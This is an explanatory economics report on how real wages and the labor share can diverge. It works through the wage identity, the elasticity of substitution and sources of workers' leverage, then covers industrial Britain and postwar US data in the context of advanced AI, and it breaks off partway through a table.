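# Real wages and the labor share as measures of human economic standing

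## How pay can rise while workers' share of income falls

The real wage and the labor share are two common measures of how workers fare, and they can move in opposite directions. The real wage is pay measured by the goods and services it buys. The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits. For much of the twentieth century economists thought the labor share was roughly constant. When it is constant, the average wage grows as fast as output per worker. When wages grow more slowly than output per worker, pay can buy more every year while workers as a group receive a shrinking share of income. In some models of advanced AI, wages are at or above today's level while the labor share is near zero.

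### Labor, capital and human shares

In *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2023), the economist Loukas Karabarbounis describes an economy that produces 100 dollars of output. Companies pay workers 60 dollars and keep 40 as profits, then pay 20 of that to shareholders as dividends and spend the other 20 on new capital goods. The labor share is 60 percent. The other 40 percent is the capital share, the income of people who own machines, buildings, software and other assets. In an economy that runs on AI, those assets include compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems.

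Pay here includes regular wages, bonuses, tips, benefits in kind and employers' contributions to pensions and social insurance. It is harder to measure for people who work for themselves. An Uber driver's income pays for both the driver's work and the use of the car, but the tax authority sees only the total, so statisticians have to assume how it splits. Measures also differ in coverage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Estimating the US labor share* that the headline American figure leaves out government, nonprofits and farms, and covers about three quarters of the economy.

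One household can receive both labor and capital income, as a nurse with a pension fund does. It is therefore useful to also measure the human share, which is all the income people receive from work, from assets they own and from transfers such as state pensions, minus the taxes that pay for those transfers (to avoid double counting), as a fraction of total income. Today the human share is close to 100 percent, because nearly every company ultimately belongs to some person, fund or government. It would stay there even if a single family owned every data center on earth, so a high human share doesn't show that income is widely spread. It falls only when income goes to something that is not a person and that no person owns. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one such scenario, in which robots become legal persons, earn and spend on their own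 account, and turn humans into a minority of the world's consumers.

### The wage identity

The labor share is total pay divided by total output. Total pay is the average wage times the number of workers, so a rearrangement gives

average wage = labor share × output per worker.

This is bookkeeping, true of any economy at any date. Comparing two dates gives a rule for when wages rise:

new wage ÷ old wage = (new share ÷ old share) × (new output per worker ÷ old output per worker).

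The wage rises whenever output per worker grows by a larger factor than the labor share shrinks. Subtraction is accurate enough for the small changes of an ordinary year, but large changes require multiplication. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, subtracts inflation and productivity growth from pay growth to get the percentage change in the labor share.

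Suppose, then, that Karabarbounis's economy has one worker, and that automation raises output tenfold while the labor share drops to 12 percent.

| | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 1,000 | × 10 |
| Labor share | 60% | 12% | ÷ 5 |
| Average wage | 60 | 120 | × 2 |
| Capital income per worker | 40 | 880 | × 22 |

The worker can buy twice as much as before. The owners' income, which used to be two thirds of the wage, is now more than seven times the wage. If the labor share had fallen to 6 percent, the wage would have stayed at 60, and at 3 percent it would have halved. As long as output keeps growing, the share can keep falling without reducing the wage. With output of 100,000 per worker, a labor share of 0.12 percent still gives a wage of 120.

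The identity holds whatever causes the change, so it cannot show whether a falling share is good or bad for wages. David Autor and B.N. Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that it is often good. Automation reduces workers' share of output but also increases output, and up to a point the second effect is larger. In their model that point depends only on capital per worker, and they estimate that more automation would still raise average pay in all twelve industrialized countries they examined. Their logic is sounder than their estimate, because their equation explains less than a quarter of the variation in their adjusted output data, and the result depends on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, whose size and even sign change with the unit used to measure capital. They also acknowledge that if the share falls because firms have gained market power, wages should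 fall too.

### Replacing workers with machines

How cheaper machines affect the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using more machines per worker. If they use 10 percent more, the elasticity is 1, and labor and capital keep the same shares of income. If they use 20 percent more, the elasticity is 2, and capital's share grows. If they use only 5 percent more, perhaps because each machine still needs an operator, the elasticity is 0.5, and labor's share grows. A fall in the price of machines has the same effect on these shares as a rise in wages, since only the relative price matters. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

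Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor. Karabarbounis calls the elasticity between labor and ordinary capital one of the most controversial parameters in economics; most older research put it below 1, and some recent work puts it above. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites American estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 but warns that they come from traditional capital. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between compute and research labor in AI companies, and gets about 2.6 (easy replacement) with one way of setting up the equation and about zero (no replacement) with another.

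How easily machines can replace workers can differ between a whole economy and any firm in it. Karabarbounis imagines an industry with two firms, one that uses only labor and one that uses only machines. Neither firm can substitute one for the other. Yet when the machines improve, customers move to the firm that uses them, and the industry's labor share falls just as it would if firms could easily replace workers with machines.

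In simple models, the labor share starts to fall once the elasticity of substitution passes 1, while the wage falls only at some higher value, if at all. Between those values, pay rises while the labor share falls. In the model in James Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), better AI raises the wage unless the elasticity between labor and AI passes a threshold well above the standard estimates.

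### Which prices, and whose pay

A real wage depends on which prices are used to adjust it. According to Karabarbounis's figures, the quality-adjusted price of computers and electronics in the United States fell by 52 percent between 2001 and 2021, while the price of housing services rose by 72 percent. A worker whose dollar salary stayed the same could buy twice as much electronics in 2021 as in 2001, but about 40 percent less housing. The choice of prices will matter much more if AI makes some things nearly free while land and energy stay scarce.

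The identity requires adjusting pay for the prices of what the economy produces, but workers care about the prices of what they consume, including imports. The OECD finds in *Labour income and productivity* that real labor income has lagged behind productivity in about two thirds of its member countries since the mid-1990s. It also finds that the gap is wider with consumer prices in half of the countries with data.

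The identity also uses only the average wage, so a few very high salaries can keep both that average and the labor share up while most workers' pay lags. In the United States, net productivity grew by 59.7 percent from 1979 to 2019, while the typical worker's compensation grew by 15.8 percent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*.

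### How people get leverage

Economic leverage is the ability to influence what an economy produces and invests in, and political leverage is the ability to obtain or block decisions by the state. Both are distinct from income, and people have gained them in several ways.

The most familiar way for workers to exert pressure is to stop working. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) separates the power to halt production from the power that comes with scarce skills, low unemployment or some other income to live on. It adds the power of organization, without which the others are hard to use. The wage identity gives a rough estimate of the output lost in a stoppage. In a competitive market, an employer pays a worker about what that worker adds to output. In the example above, one absent worker in a large workforce therefore reduces output by about 60 before automation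 and 120 after it, so the real wage tracks the loss in goods. But if 1 percent of all workers walk out, total output falls by about 0.6 percent before automation and 0.12 percent after it. Employers and governments that can draw on the whole of output have much less to fear after automation, and the labor share is the better guide to this proportional loss.

The labor share indicates how much output would fall only when a stoppage is small. If everyone stops working, the loss also depends on the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 2, the standard formula implies that output falls by 84 percent when the labor share is 60 percent and by 23 percent when it is 12 percent. With an elasticity of 1 or less, output falls to zero, however small the labor share.

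Alfred Marshall observed in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that a small share can even be an advantage. Plasterers' wages are a minor part of the cost of a house, so a 50 percent raise hardly changes its price, and if nobody can build without plasterers, they may well get it. Their leverage depends on being essential, which high pay does not prove. Fernando Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike. By contrast, he says, medieval peasants were essential because they grew all the food, but they were too scattered and illiterate to act together.

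Spending is a second source of influence, since firms make what buyers will pay for. A household's real income determines what it can buy, but its influence on what the economy produces depends on its share of total spending. That influence therefore depends more on the human share and its distribution than on the labor share. Influence through ownership also depends on how much of the total someone holds. In Karabarbounis's example, companies use profits to buy the 20 dollars of new capital goods, and those who control the companies decide what to buy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes spreading this kind of control by giving each citizen a key to a portion of compute, which they could use or lease out. The key is meant to replace workers' power to withhold labor.

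Votes are equal whatever people earn, so neither real wages nor the labor share directly affects them, but money does buy influence over what governments do. The Nation (2025) argued that an ordinary American would have far less political power than a millionaire even after major reforms of campaign finance and lobbying. People's power may also depend on what the state needs from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI step by step, points out that a government has less to lose by curtailing average people's power if it collects little tax from them.

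As a last resort, the poor can revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model a poor majority that can seize the economy's capital but destroys part of it in the process. If the rich offer nothing, the poor gain from revolt when the fraction of capital that survives is larger than the fraction of income they already have, whatever the level of income. A majority with 60 percent of income gains only if more than 60 percent of the capital survives, but a majority with 12 percent gains even if seven eighths of the capital is destroyed. The model assumes that revolts always succeed and that an extra dollar is worth as much to the comfortable as to the hungry. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson also account for absolute conditions, since the threat of revolt is strongest when people have little to lose, as in a recession.

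### Living standards or relative claims

Many economists would say that the real wage is what counts, because it determines how much food, heating and medicine workers can buy. A worker offered 12 percent of 1,000 or 60 percent of 100 has good reason to take the 12 percent, which comes to 120 instead of 60. Policies that raise the labor share can leave wages lower than they would otherwise have been. Higher pay also gives workers some leverage, because those with savings can turn down a bad job, hold out longer in a strike or buy shares. On this view, the danger is absolute disempowerment, where people can no longer meet even their basic needs although the economy as a whole is rich.

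The rival view is that a person's position depends on what others can claim. Marx distinguished real from relative wages for this reason. Bernstein quotes a recent American comparison in which real hourly wages have risen 3 percent since the end of 2019 and profits 50 percent. He treats the labor share as a sign of where the gains from growth are going and who has the power to direct them. Some things people want are also in fixed supply, such as a seat in parliament, a plot in the capital or a minister's attention. Someone with seven times as much money as the rest can outbid them for these, however much bread everyone has. According to a summary by Harvard's Ash Center, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further and holds that people can be truly free only in an equal society. People who hold the rival view worry about relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose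 influence over the economy compared with other actors.

Real wages and the labor share don't capture everything people get from work. For *What is Work For?*, Julian Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth of workers said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. The offer was hypothetical, and the results are mixed. The workers who most valued status asked for the least money to quit, and a majority of them planned to start a business or look for another job. Still, people who receive a transfer equal to their wage may lose the standing their job gave them.

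The dispute turns on whether high living standards can last, and can be worth having, for people who have little say over the economy that provides them. Arithmetic cannot decide that. Evidence has to come from cases where the two measures moved apart, and four questions apply to each of them:

1. What happened to real wages?
2. What happened to the labor share?
3. Who held the other claims on output and investment?
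4. What could ordinary people obtain or prevent?

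## Britain from 1780 to 1914: wages, profits and the vote

Britain was the first country to industrialize, and economists soon asked whether its workers could get more goods and still lose ground. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo argued that landlords, capitalists and laborers divide a country's produce in proportions that change as the country develops, and he judged wages by those proportions. In his example, laborers at first get 25 of every hundred hats, coats and quarters of corn, landlords get 25 and capitalists get 50. Better machinery then doubles output with the same amount of labor, and the split changes to 22, 22 and 56. Laborers now get 44 goods for every 25 they got before, but Ricardo held that their wages had fallen. He valued goods by the labor it took to make them, so each hat was worth half as much as before, and the laborers'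 44 goods were worth only as much as 22 had been. His "wages" are close to what economists now call the labor share.

In *Theories of Surplus Value*, written in 1861–63, Karl Marx counted Ricardo's study of wages as a proportion of the product among his great merits. Earlier economists had looked only at how much the worker got to live on. Proportional wages showed where workers stood in relation to other classes, which Marx thought depended more on relative than on absolute wages.

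He had already separated three senses of "wages" in *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849). Nominal wages are the money a worker receives, real wages are the goods it buys, and relative wages are labor's part of the newly created value compared with capital's. In a good year, Marx wrote, wages might rise by 5 percent and profits by 30 percent. If the two were equal at the start, labor's share drops from 50 percent to about 45, although every worker is better paid. Marx compared the worker to the owner of a small house, which is good enough while the neighbors' houses are small too but seems like a hut when a palace goes up next door. Enlarging the house doesn't help if the palace grows as fast. The worker's material position improves, he wrote, but "at the cost of his social position". He thought this affected workers' power as well as their contentment, because growing profits add to the capital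 on which they depend for employment.

In his 1865 address *Value, Price and Profit*, Marx described a case in which the worker's share falls but the real wage doesn't change. A worker creates six shillings of value in a day, keeps three and leaves three to the employer. Necessities then become cheaper, so that two shillings buy what three used to, and the employer cuts the wage to two. Profit rises from three shillings to four, and the worker's share falls from a half to a third. Marx concluded that the worker's social position had fallen too, and that workers who resisted such a cut were only trying to keep their place. His arithmetic is correct, but he only asserted that a smaller share means a weaker position. British wages and electoral reforms allow a rough test of that claim.

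### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, described an England whose industrialists grew rich while its workers stayed poor. Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) quantifies this contrast. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but the real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. By the wage identity, labor's share therefore shrank by almost a quarter in the first period and grew by about a sixth in the second.

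Allen's direct estimates of the shares follow the same pattern. Labor's share of national income was about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century, around half in the mid-nineteenth, and about 60 percent again by 1900, but it slipped in the decade before the First World War. Capital's share more than doubled, from 20 percent to over 40, and stayed near that level. Landlords' share fell throughout. Workers fared worst from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 percent a year but the real wage did not grow.

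Allen estimates profits by subtracting wages (average earnings times the number of workers) and rent (rent per acre times the area of farmland) from national output. Any error in wages therefore produces an equal and opposite error in profits. The earnings come from an index for manual workers by the historian Charles Feinstein, which Allen raises by 14 percent to allow for salaried employees and the self-employed. He has output figures for only five years between 1760 and 1860 and interpolates the rest. He also makes no adjustment for a longer working year, so part of the growth in output per worker may come from people working more.

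Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital, rather than to the more familiar explanation that machines replaced people. In his model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is about 0.2, which means that each job required a nearly fixed amount of equipment, housing and urban infrastructure. New techniques after 1800 made workers more productive, which had the same effect as adding workers. Capital became scarce, the rate of profit doubled and capital's share of income rose. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents, so capitalists and landlords paid for the country's investment and directed it. Investment grew with profits, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. Rapid population growth had made the shortage worse,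 and the pause almost disappears when Allen runs the model without it.

The recovery in labor's share depended on the low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If the elasticity had been above 1, the same accumulation of capital would have pushed labor's share down further instead of stabilizing it.

### The dispute over the figures

Nicholas Crafts, who helped produce the output estimates Allen used, denies that labor's share fell. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he first narrows the gap between growth in wages and growth in output per worker. Using Allen's own cost-of-living index, he finds that the real wage rose by 18 percent between 1780 and 1840 instead of 12, and he puts growth in output per worker at 39 percent instead of 46.

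Crafts's larger objection is that Allen adjusted for the prices workers paid, when the labor share should be calculated using the prices of what Britain produced. These prices diverged because cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper. On newer data, output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840. Pay rose by 27 percent after Crafts adjusts for the prices workers faced, but by 40 percent using the prices of British output. Living standards could therefore lag behind productivity without employers keeping a larger share of what they sold. Capital's share did rise, from 17 percent in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but the loss fell on landlords, whose share dropped from 22 percent to 8.5 percent. Crafts describes this as a transfer from the old rich to the new rich.

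Gregory Clark, another economic historian, is even more optimistic about wages. The table compares the three sets of estimates. Allen's shares are decade averages from his dataset, as Crafts reports them, and are a few points lower than the round numbers in Allen's text.

| | Growth of real wage, 1780–1840 | Labor share, 1780 | Labor share, 1840 | Labor share, 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 12% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
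| Crafts | 21% | 56.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 60.3% | 64.5% | 65.1% |

Allen rejects Clark's figures because he thinks parts of Clark's price index are worse than Feinstein's. He also thinks Clark overstates national income in 1801, and so understates later growth, by using rents from new leases, which cost more than existing ones during inflation. Allen still finds a pause when he uses Clark's wages, though a milder one. Crafts also keeps Feinstein's wage data, so his disagreement with Allen doesn't depend on Clark being right.

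The evidence for slow growth in living standards in the early nineteenth century holds up better under these revisions than the evidence for a fall in labor's share. Allen's estimate of a 44 percent labor share in 1860 is far below the other estimates, including his own later ones. In 2019 he used tables of class incomes compiled at the time and got 56.6 percent for both 1798 and 1846. If that is right, workers kept their share of income while their purchasing power lagged, which is almost the reverse of the case Marx worried about. Crafts advises economists to look elsewhere for a precedent for AI that combines rapid technical progress with a collapsing labor share.

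National averages also hide what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. Handloom weavers' earnings fell from 276 pence a week in 1805, when mechanical spinning had made yarn plentiful, to 75 pence in 1830, after the power loom had arrived. The number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

### Who got the vote, and when

Before 1832 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. There was no secret ballot, and in many constituencies a landowner or other patron effectively chose the members of Parliament. Manchester had no member of its own. The owners of the new factories received a growing share of national income but in many places had little formal say in government.

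Parliament widened the electorate through three reforms before the First World War. Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing from Within*, calculate how many men gained the vote under each. The table shows their figures beside wages and the labor share.

| Reform | Main new voters | Adult men with the vote | Real wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class householders and larger tenants | 11.8% → 17.4% | Flat or nearly so, 1800–1830 | Falling (Allen) or rising slightly (Crafts) |
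| 1867 | Urban workers | → 33% | Up 0.9 to 1.0% a year, 1830–1860 | Near its lowest (Allen) or about 60% (Crafts) |
| 1884 | Farm laborers | → about 55% | Up 1.6% a year, 1860–1900 | Rising (Allen) |

Each of the three reforms increased the number of voters by about half or more, whether pay had been flat for three decades or was rising fast. When urban workers won the vote in 1867, labor's share of income was close to its lowest level of the century on Allen's figures and had changed little on Crafts's. Three reforms are too few to rule out a slower or indirect influence, but an observer could not have used either wages or the labor share to predict when the next reform would come.

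### Fear of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people who monopolize political power share it to prevent a revolution. Unrest is temporary, and the poor know that the rich can take back any benefits once it ends. The vote is harder to take back and changes who will make future policy, so it works as a promise of later redistribution. If they are also right that revolt becomes more attractive to the poor when their share of income is smaller, then, contrary to what Marx feared, a falling labor share can strengthen workers' political position.

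The best evidence on Britain comes from the Swing riots, an uprising of farm laborers that began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across the English countryside. One of its causes was the threshing machine, which took away the laborers' winter earnings. The riots peaked between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. Parliamentary reform was one issue among several in the first election, but the second was effectively a referendum on the reform bill, which the Whigs and the few Radicals supported and most Tories opposed.

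Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of each constituency's seats that reformers won in 1831, controlling for its vote in 1830. Constituencies with more riots nearby moved further toward reform. By the simplest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains between the two elections. The number of riots doesn't predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them took place, so it is less likely that riots broke out where reform was already popular.

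To deal with that possibility more fully, Aidt and Franck predicted the number of riots near each constituency from its travel time to Sevenoaks, where the riots began before spreading along the roads. This method and a related one give effects two to five times as large, enough to explain all of the reformers' gains. The Sevenoaks estimates are valid only if distance from that village affected the 1831 vote solely through the riots. Saiegh (2024) reanalyzed the data in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and attributes the gap between the large and small estimates to effects that differ between places and don't rise linearly with the number of riots. The smaller estimate, which is still substantial, is safer to rely on.

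The demand for reform predated the riots. Whig leaders had wanted a limited reform long before 1830, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. The House of Commons approved the bill by 302 votes to 301 in March 1831, and the election that followed produced a solid majority for it. Aidt and Franck (2019) study the March vote in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and find that peaceful agitation, mass support for reform and some members' hopes of electoral advantage also played an important part. After the House of Lords rejected the bill and the prime minister resigned, there was more unrest in the industrial towns before the king promised to create new lords if the bill needed them. Some evidence suggests that middle-class political associations supported those protests.

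The farm laborers got nothing from the act. The Whig government suppressed their riots by force and gave the vote to men with property, so laborers had to wait until 1884 for it. They had frightened the voters of 1831 into supporting reform, but they could not decide whom the reform would include.

### Competition among the rich

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) show that an elite may widen the vote even when nobody threatens it. A politician facing a small electorate can win by giving jobs and favors to the voters most likely to switch sides, while other wealthy voters help pay for those favors and receive little. In a large electorate the same favors reach a smaller fraction of voters, so politicians have more reason to offer public goods, which everyone can use. When public goods become valuable enough, a majority of existing voters gains from letting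 more people vote.

Public services such as sewers and clean water had become very valuable in British cities. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s, more than ten years below the national figure, a loss that a wage index does not measure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32 and could spread from poor districts to rich ones. As the electorate grew, the share of government spending by local authorities, which built sewers and supplied clean water, rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890. Poor relief fell from 2 percent of national output in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. Lizzeri and Persico see this decline as a problem for the theory that the rich were redistributing money to the poor to prevent a revolution.

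The fall in poor relief is weaker evidence than it looks, at least for the first reform. The voters of 1832 were property owners who paid for relief but did not receive it, so one would expect them to cut it. Lizzeri and Persico also acknowledge that workers may have gained in ways that public spending doesn't reflect, and say their theory is compatible with some fear of revolt.

Basu and colleagues question both accounts. They used 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what percentage of men each member wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s, other things being equal, Liberals favored an electorate more than 50 percentage points larger than Conservatives did. Members from constituencies with very unequal earnings wanted an electorate 10 to 20 points smaller than members from very equal ones did. Basu and colleagues conclude that declining inequality made reform easier,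 because the well-off had less to fear from poorer voters. They warn that studies of a single reform can exaggerate the importance of riots, and they treat better public services as a result of the wider vote more than a reason for it.

Their finding is in tension with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a more unequal society gives the poor a stronger reason to revolt. Both effects can be real, since inequality may make reform riskier for elites to refuse while also giving them more to lose by granting it. Outside Britain, the evidence favors the threat of revolution as an explanation. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of voting rights around the world, finds that governments extended the vote to poorer classes mostly in response to revolutionary pressure, while electoral calculation had more to do with extending it to women.

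### Pay, share or organization

The 1840s are hard to explain if leverage follows either measure. On Crafts's figures, the real wage rose by 17 percent between 1840 and 1850, more than in the sixty years from 1770 to 1830, and labor's share rose from 59 to 65 percent. Yet Parliament conceded nothing to the Chartists, a mass movement for working men's right to vote, even at the height of their power in the spring of 1848, when revolutions were breaking out across Europe. In 1846 workers had won the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept bread expensive, but in that campaign they had industrialists on their side against the landowners.

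Numbers and organization were therefore not enough to win the vote unless the powerful were divided. In 1832 reformers had the support of the government and of property owners who demonstrated in the streets, while the Chartists had neither. A defeat over wages, however, could be temporary. Marx reported that factory owners cut wages by 10 percent after the repeal of the Corn Laws, and that their workers resisted without success at first but later won the money back.

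After the reform of 1867, Parliament recognized trade unions and legalized strikes. Lizzeri and Persico think these changes probably raised wages. From 1860 to 1900 the real wage grew by 1.6 percent a year and output per worker by only 1.0 percent. Allen's model reproduces much of this improvement without including unions, though it fits the period after 1860 less closely than the one before. To the extent that unions contributed, political and economic leverage raised labor's share, rather than the other way around.

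Employers needed workers throughout the century. With an elasticity of substitution as low as Allen's, a general strike would have halted production in 1800 as surely as in 1900, whatever the labor share. Over that period, workers gained more legal freedom to organize one. Britain therefore can't test the claim that democracy would end if labor lost its economic role, because labor never lost that role.

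By 1900 the real wage was more than double its 1840 level, but the 1884 reform had left about 45 percent of adult men and all women without a vote in parliamentary elections. Parliament did not extend the franchise again until 1918. Basu and colleagues find that many Conservatives accepted votes for all men only under the shock of the First World War, which arguably made it harder to keep excluding them.

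## The United States since 1947: higher pay and a record low labor share

The official quarterly figures for the labor share begin in 1947. Most American adults already had the vote by then, unlike the British workers who were trying to gain a say in government in the nineteenth century, though southern states kept most of their Black citizens from using it until the 1960s. Since 1947, American workers' share of income has shrunk while their pay has risen.

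### The official figures

Workers in the nonfarm business sector received 65.8 percent of its output at the start of 1947 and 66.4 percent at the end of 1960, the highest figure in a table that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 2017. Their share fell slowly to 62.8 percent by the end of 2000, then much faster to 56.0 percent by the end of 2011. It partly recovered before falling to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). More than three quarters of the fall since 1960 had happened by the end of 2011, so today's AI systems can't explain most of it, whatever effect AI has on the share in projections such as The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030.

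The fall to 53.0 percent continued a decline in the labor share. The index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series now implies a share of about 54.0 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and 53.4 percent for the second. The Bureau had earlier published 53.7 and 52.8 percent for those quarters, which would make 53.0 percent look like a small recovery, but it has since revised its figures back to 2021. The revision also affected real hourly compensation, the Bureau's measure of the real wage. In September the Bureau reported that this was 0.1 percent lower in the second quarter than a year before, and in November it changed the figure to a rise of 1.1 percent. Another revision is due on December 8. Half-point movements from one quarter to the next deserve little weight, but a fall of 13 points over 65 years is far too large to be the result of revisions.

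Real hourly compensation grew by 2.6 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, nearly doubling, but by only 0.9 percent a year from 1973 to 1979, according to The Editor's Desk's *The compensation-productivity gap* (2011). Together, the Bureau's growth rates imply that an hour of work now buys between three and four times as much as in 1947, while output per hour is between five and six times as high. In the third quarter of 2026, real hourly compensation was 1.0 percent higher than a year earlier. Compared with their 2017 averages, real hourly compensation was 10.8 percent higher and output per hour was 21.9 percent higher.

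These are averages, and most workers did worse. Production and nonsupervisory workers hold more than four fifths of wage and salary jobs. Their real hourly compensation rose about 4 percent, from $24.13 in 2004 to $25.06 in 2013, according to the Economic Policy Institute (EPI).

### How much of the fall is real

Some dispute how far the labor share has fallen. *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, puts labor's share of net business income at about two thirds for almost the whole postwar period. Net income excludes depreciation, the part of output that only replaces worn-out equipment and so cannot be spent. If companies buy more software and computers, which wear out or become obsolete quickly, depreciation grows and the official share falls even if owners are no richer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics agrees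 that net output may be the better basis for judging how workers share in what is available to consume. But the Heritage figures predate the latest falls.

The Bureau also assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour for their work as employees do. For 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, the labor income estimated this way exceeded the total income of the self-employed, so the Bureau probably overstated the labor share of the 1980s and its later decline. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the decline they studied to this assumption.

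A measure that avoids the problem is also at a low. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 may be the only one since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The measure covers the whole economy and counts no self-employment income as pay, so its level isn't comparable with the Bureau's 53.0 percent.

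### Why pay fell behind output

The gap between real pay and output per hour depends on the labor share and on the difference between consumer and output prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* separates the two effects up to 2015. The last row of the table applies the same method to the indexes in the Bureau's November release. All figures are percentage points a year, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

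| Period | Shortfall of real pay growth | Due to the labor share | Due to prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1973–1990 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| 2000–2015 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 2017–2026 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Prices account for nearly all of the shortfall between 1973 and 2000, much as Crafts found for industrial Britain. The falling labor share has been the larger cause only since 2000.

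The money that no longer goes to workers goes to profits, interest, rent, taxes on production and the replacement of equipment. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, these payments rose by 6.0 percent per unit of output, while labor costs per unit rose by 2.4 percent. Profits per unit at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8 percent in the year to the second quarter, according to the Bureau's September figures. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the corporate shares and mutual funds held by households, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*. Ordinary families have a small claim on profits through pension funds, but fund managers usually vote the shares.

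Economists disagree about why the share fell. Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman studied more than 50 countries and attributed about half of the decline to cheaper capital goods, especially computers, which led firms to replace workers. Elsby and his colleagues blamed imports of parts made by lower-paid foreign workers. Robert Lawrence argued that labor and capital are complements, and that workers' share fell because technical progress made labor, in effect, more abundant. The cause matters for wages because a fall in the share can leave workers better off only if it comes with extra output.

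### Did the falling share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik argue that the fall did come with extra output, and that it helped to raise American pay. They begin with the wage identity and assume constant returns to scale, which means that twice as many workers with twice as much capital produce twice as much. They then imagine a range of technologies, each with its own labor share. Output per hour, y, depends only on capital per hour, k, and on the labor share of the technology in use, λ:

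wage = λ × y(k, λ).

A more automated technology has a lower λ and, if it is any good, a higher y. Suppose the share drops from 60 percent to 59. Workers lose a sixtieth of their pay, so the wage rises only if output grows by more than about 1.7 percent. If the wage is highest at some share between 0 and 1, λ\*, the gain and the loss from a small change exactly cancel there:

1 ÷ λ\* = −∂ ln y ÷ ∂λ.

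The right-hand side is the proportional loss of output from a small increase in the labor share. It depends only on k and λ, so the equation determines λ\* once k is known. This proves the theorem that the wage-maximizing labor share depends only on capital per worker. More automation raises wages when the labor share is above λ\* and lowers them when it is below.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost immediately from its assumptions and doesn't establish which side of λ\* a real economy is on. To find out, Autor and Kausik fit a standard production function to American data for 1954 to 2019 and to shorter series for Japan and ten European countries. They estimate that all twelve countries are above λ\*. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share (from 60 percent to 59.4, say) would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. The American share fell by about 0.1 percent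 a year, which on this estimate added 0.24 percent a year to wages, or 15.7 percent of their actual growth. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly, which Autor and Kausik estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

A simpler function, close to the fitted one, shows why these estimates change with the unit of capital:

y = A × k^(1 − λ),

where A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital don't explain. Automation lowers λ and so raises the exponent, while A stays the same. The published American estimate implies average capital of about 180 dollars per hour worked. Raising 180 to a higher power gives a larger number, so automation increases output. But 180 dollars is also 0.18 thousand dollars, and raising 0.18 to a higher power gives a smaller number. The table puts the same quantity of capital into Autor and Kausik's formula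 in three units, with a labor share of 62 percent and their other coefficient unchanged.

| Unit of capital | Capital per hour | Effect on the wage of a 1% fall in the labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,000 | +5.7% |
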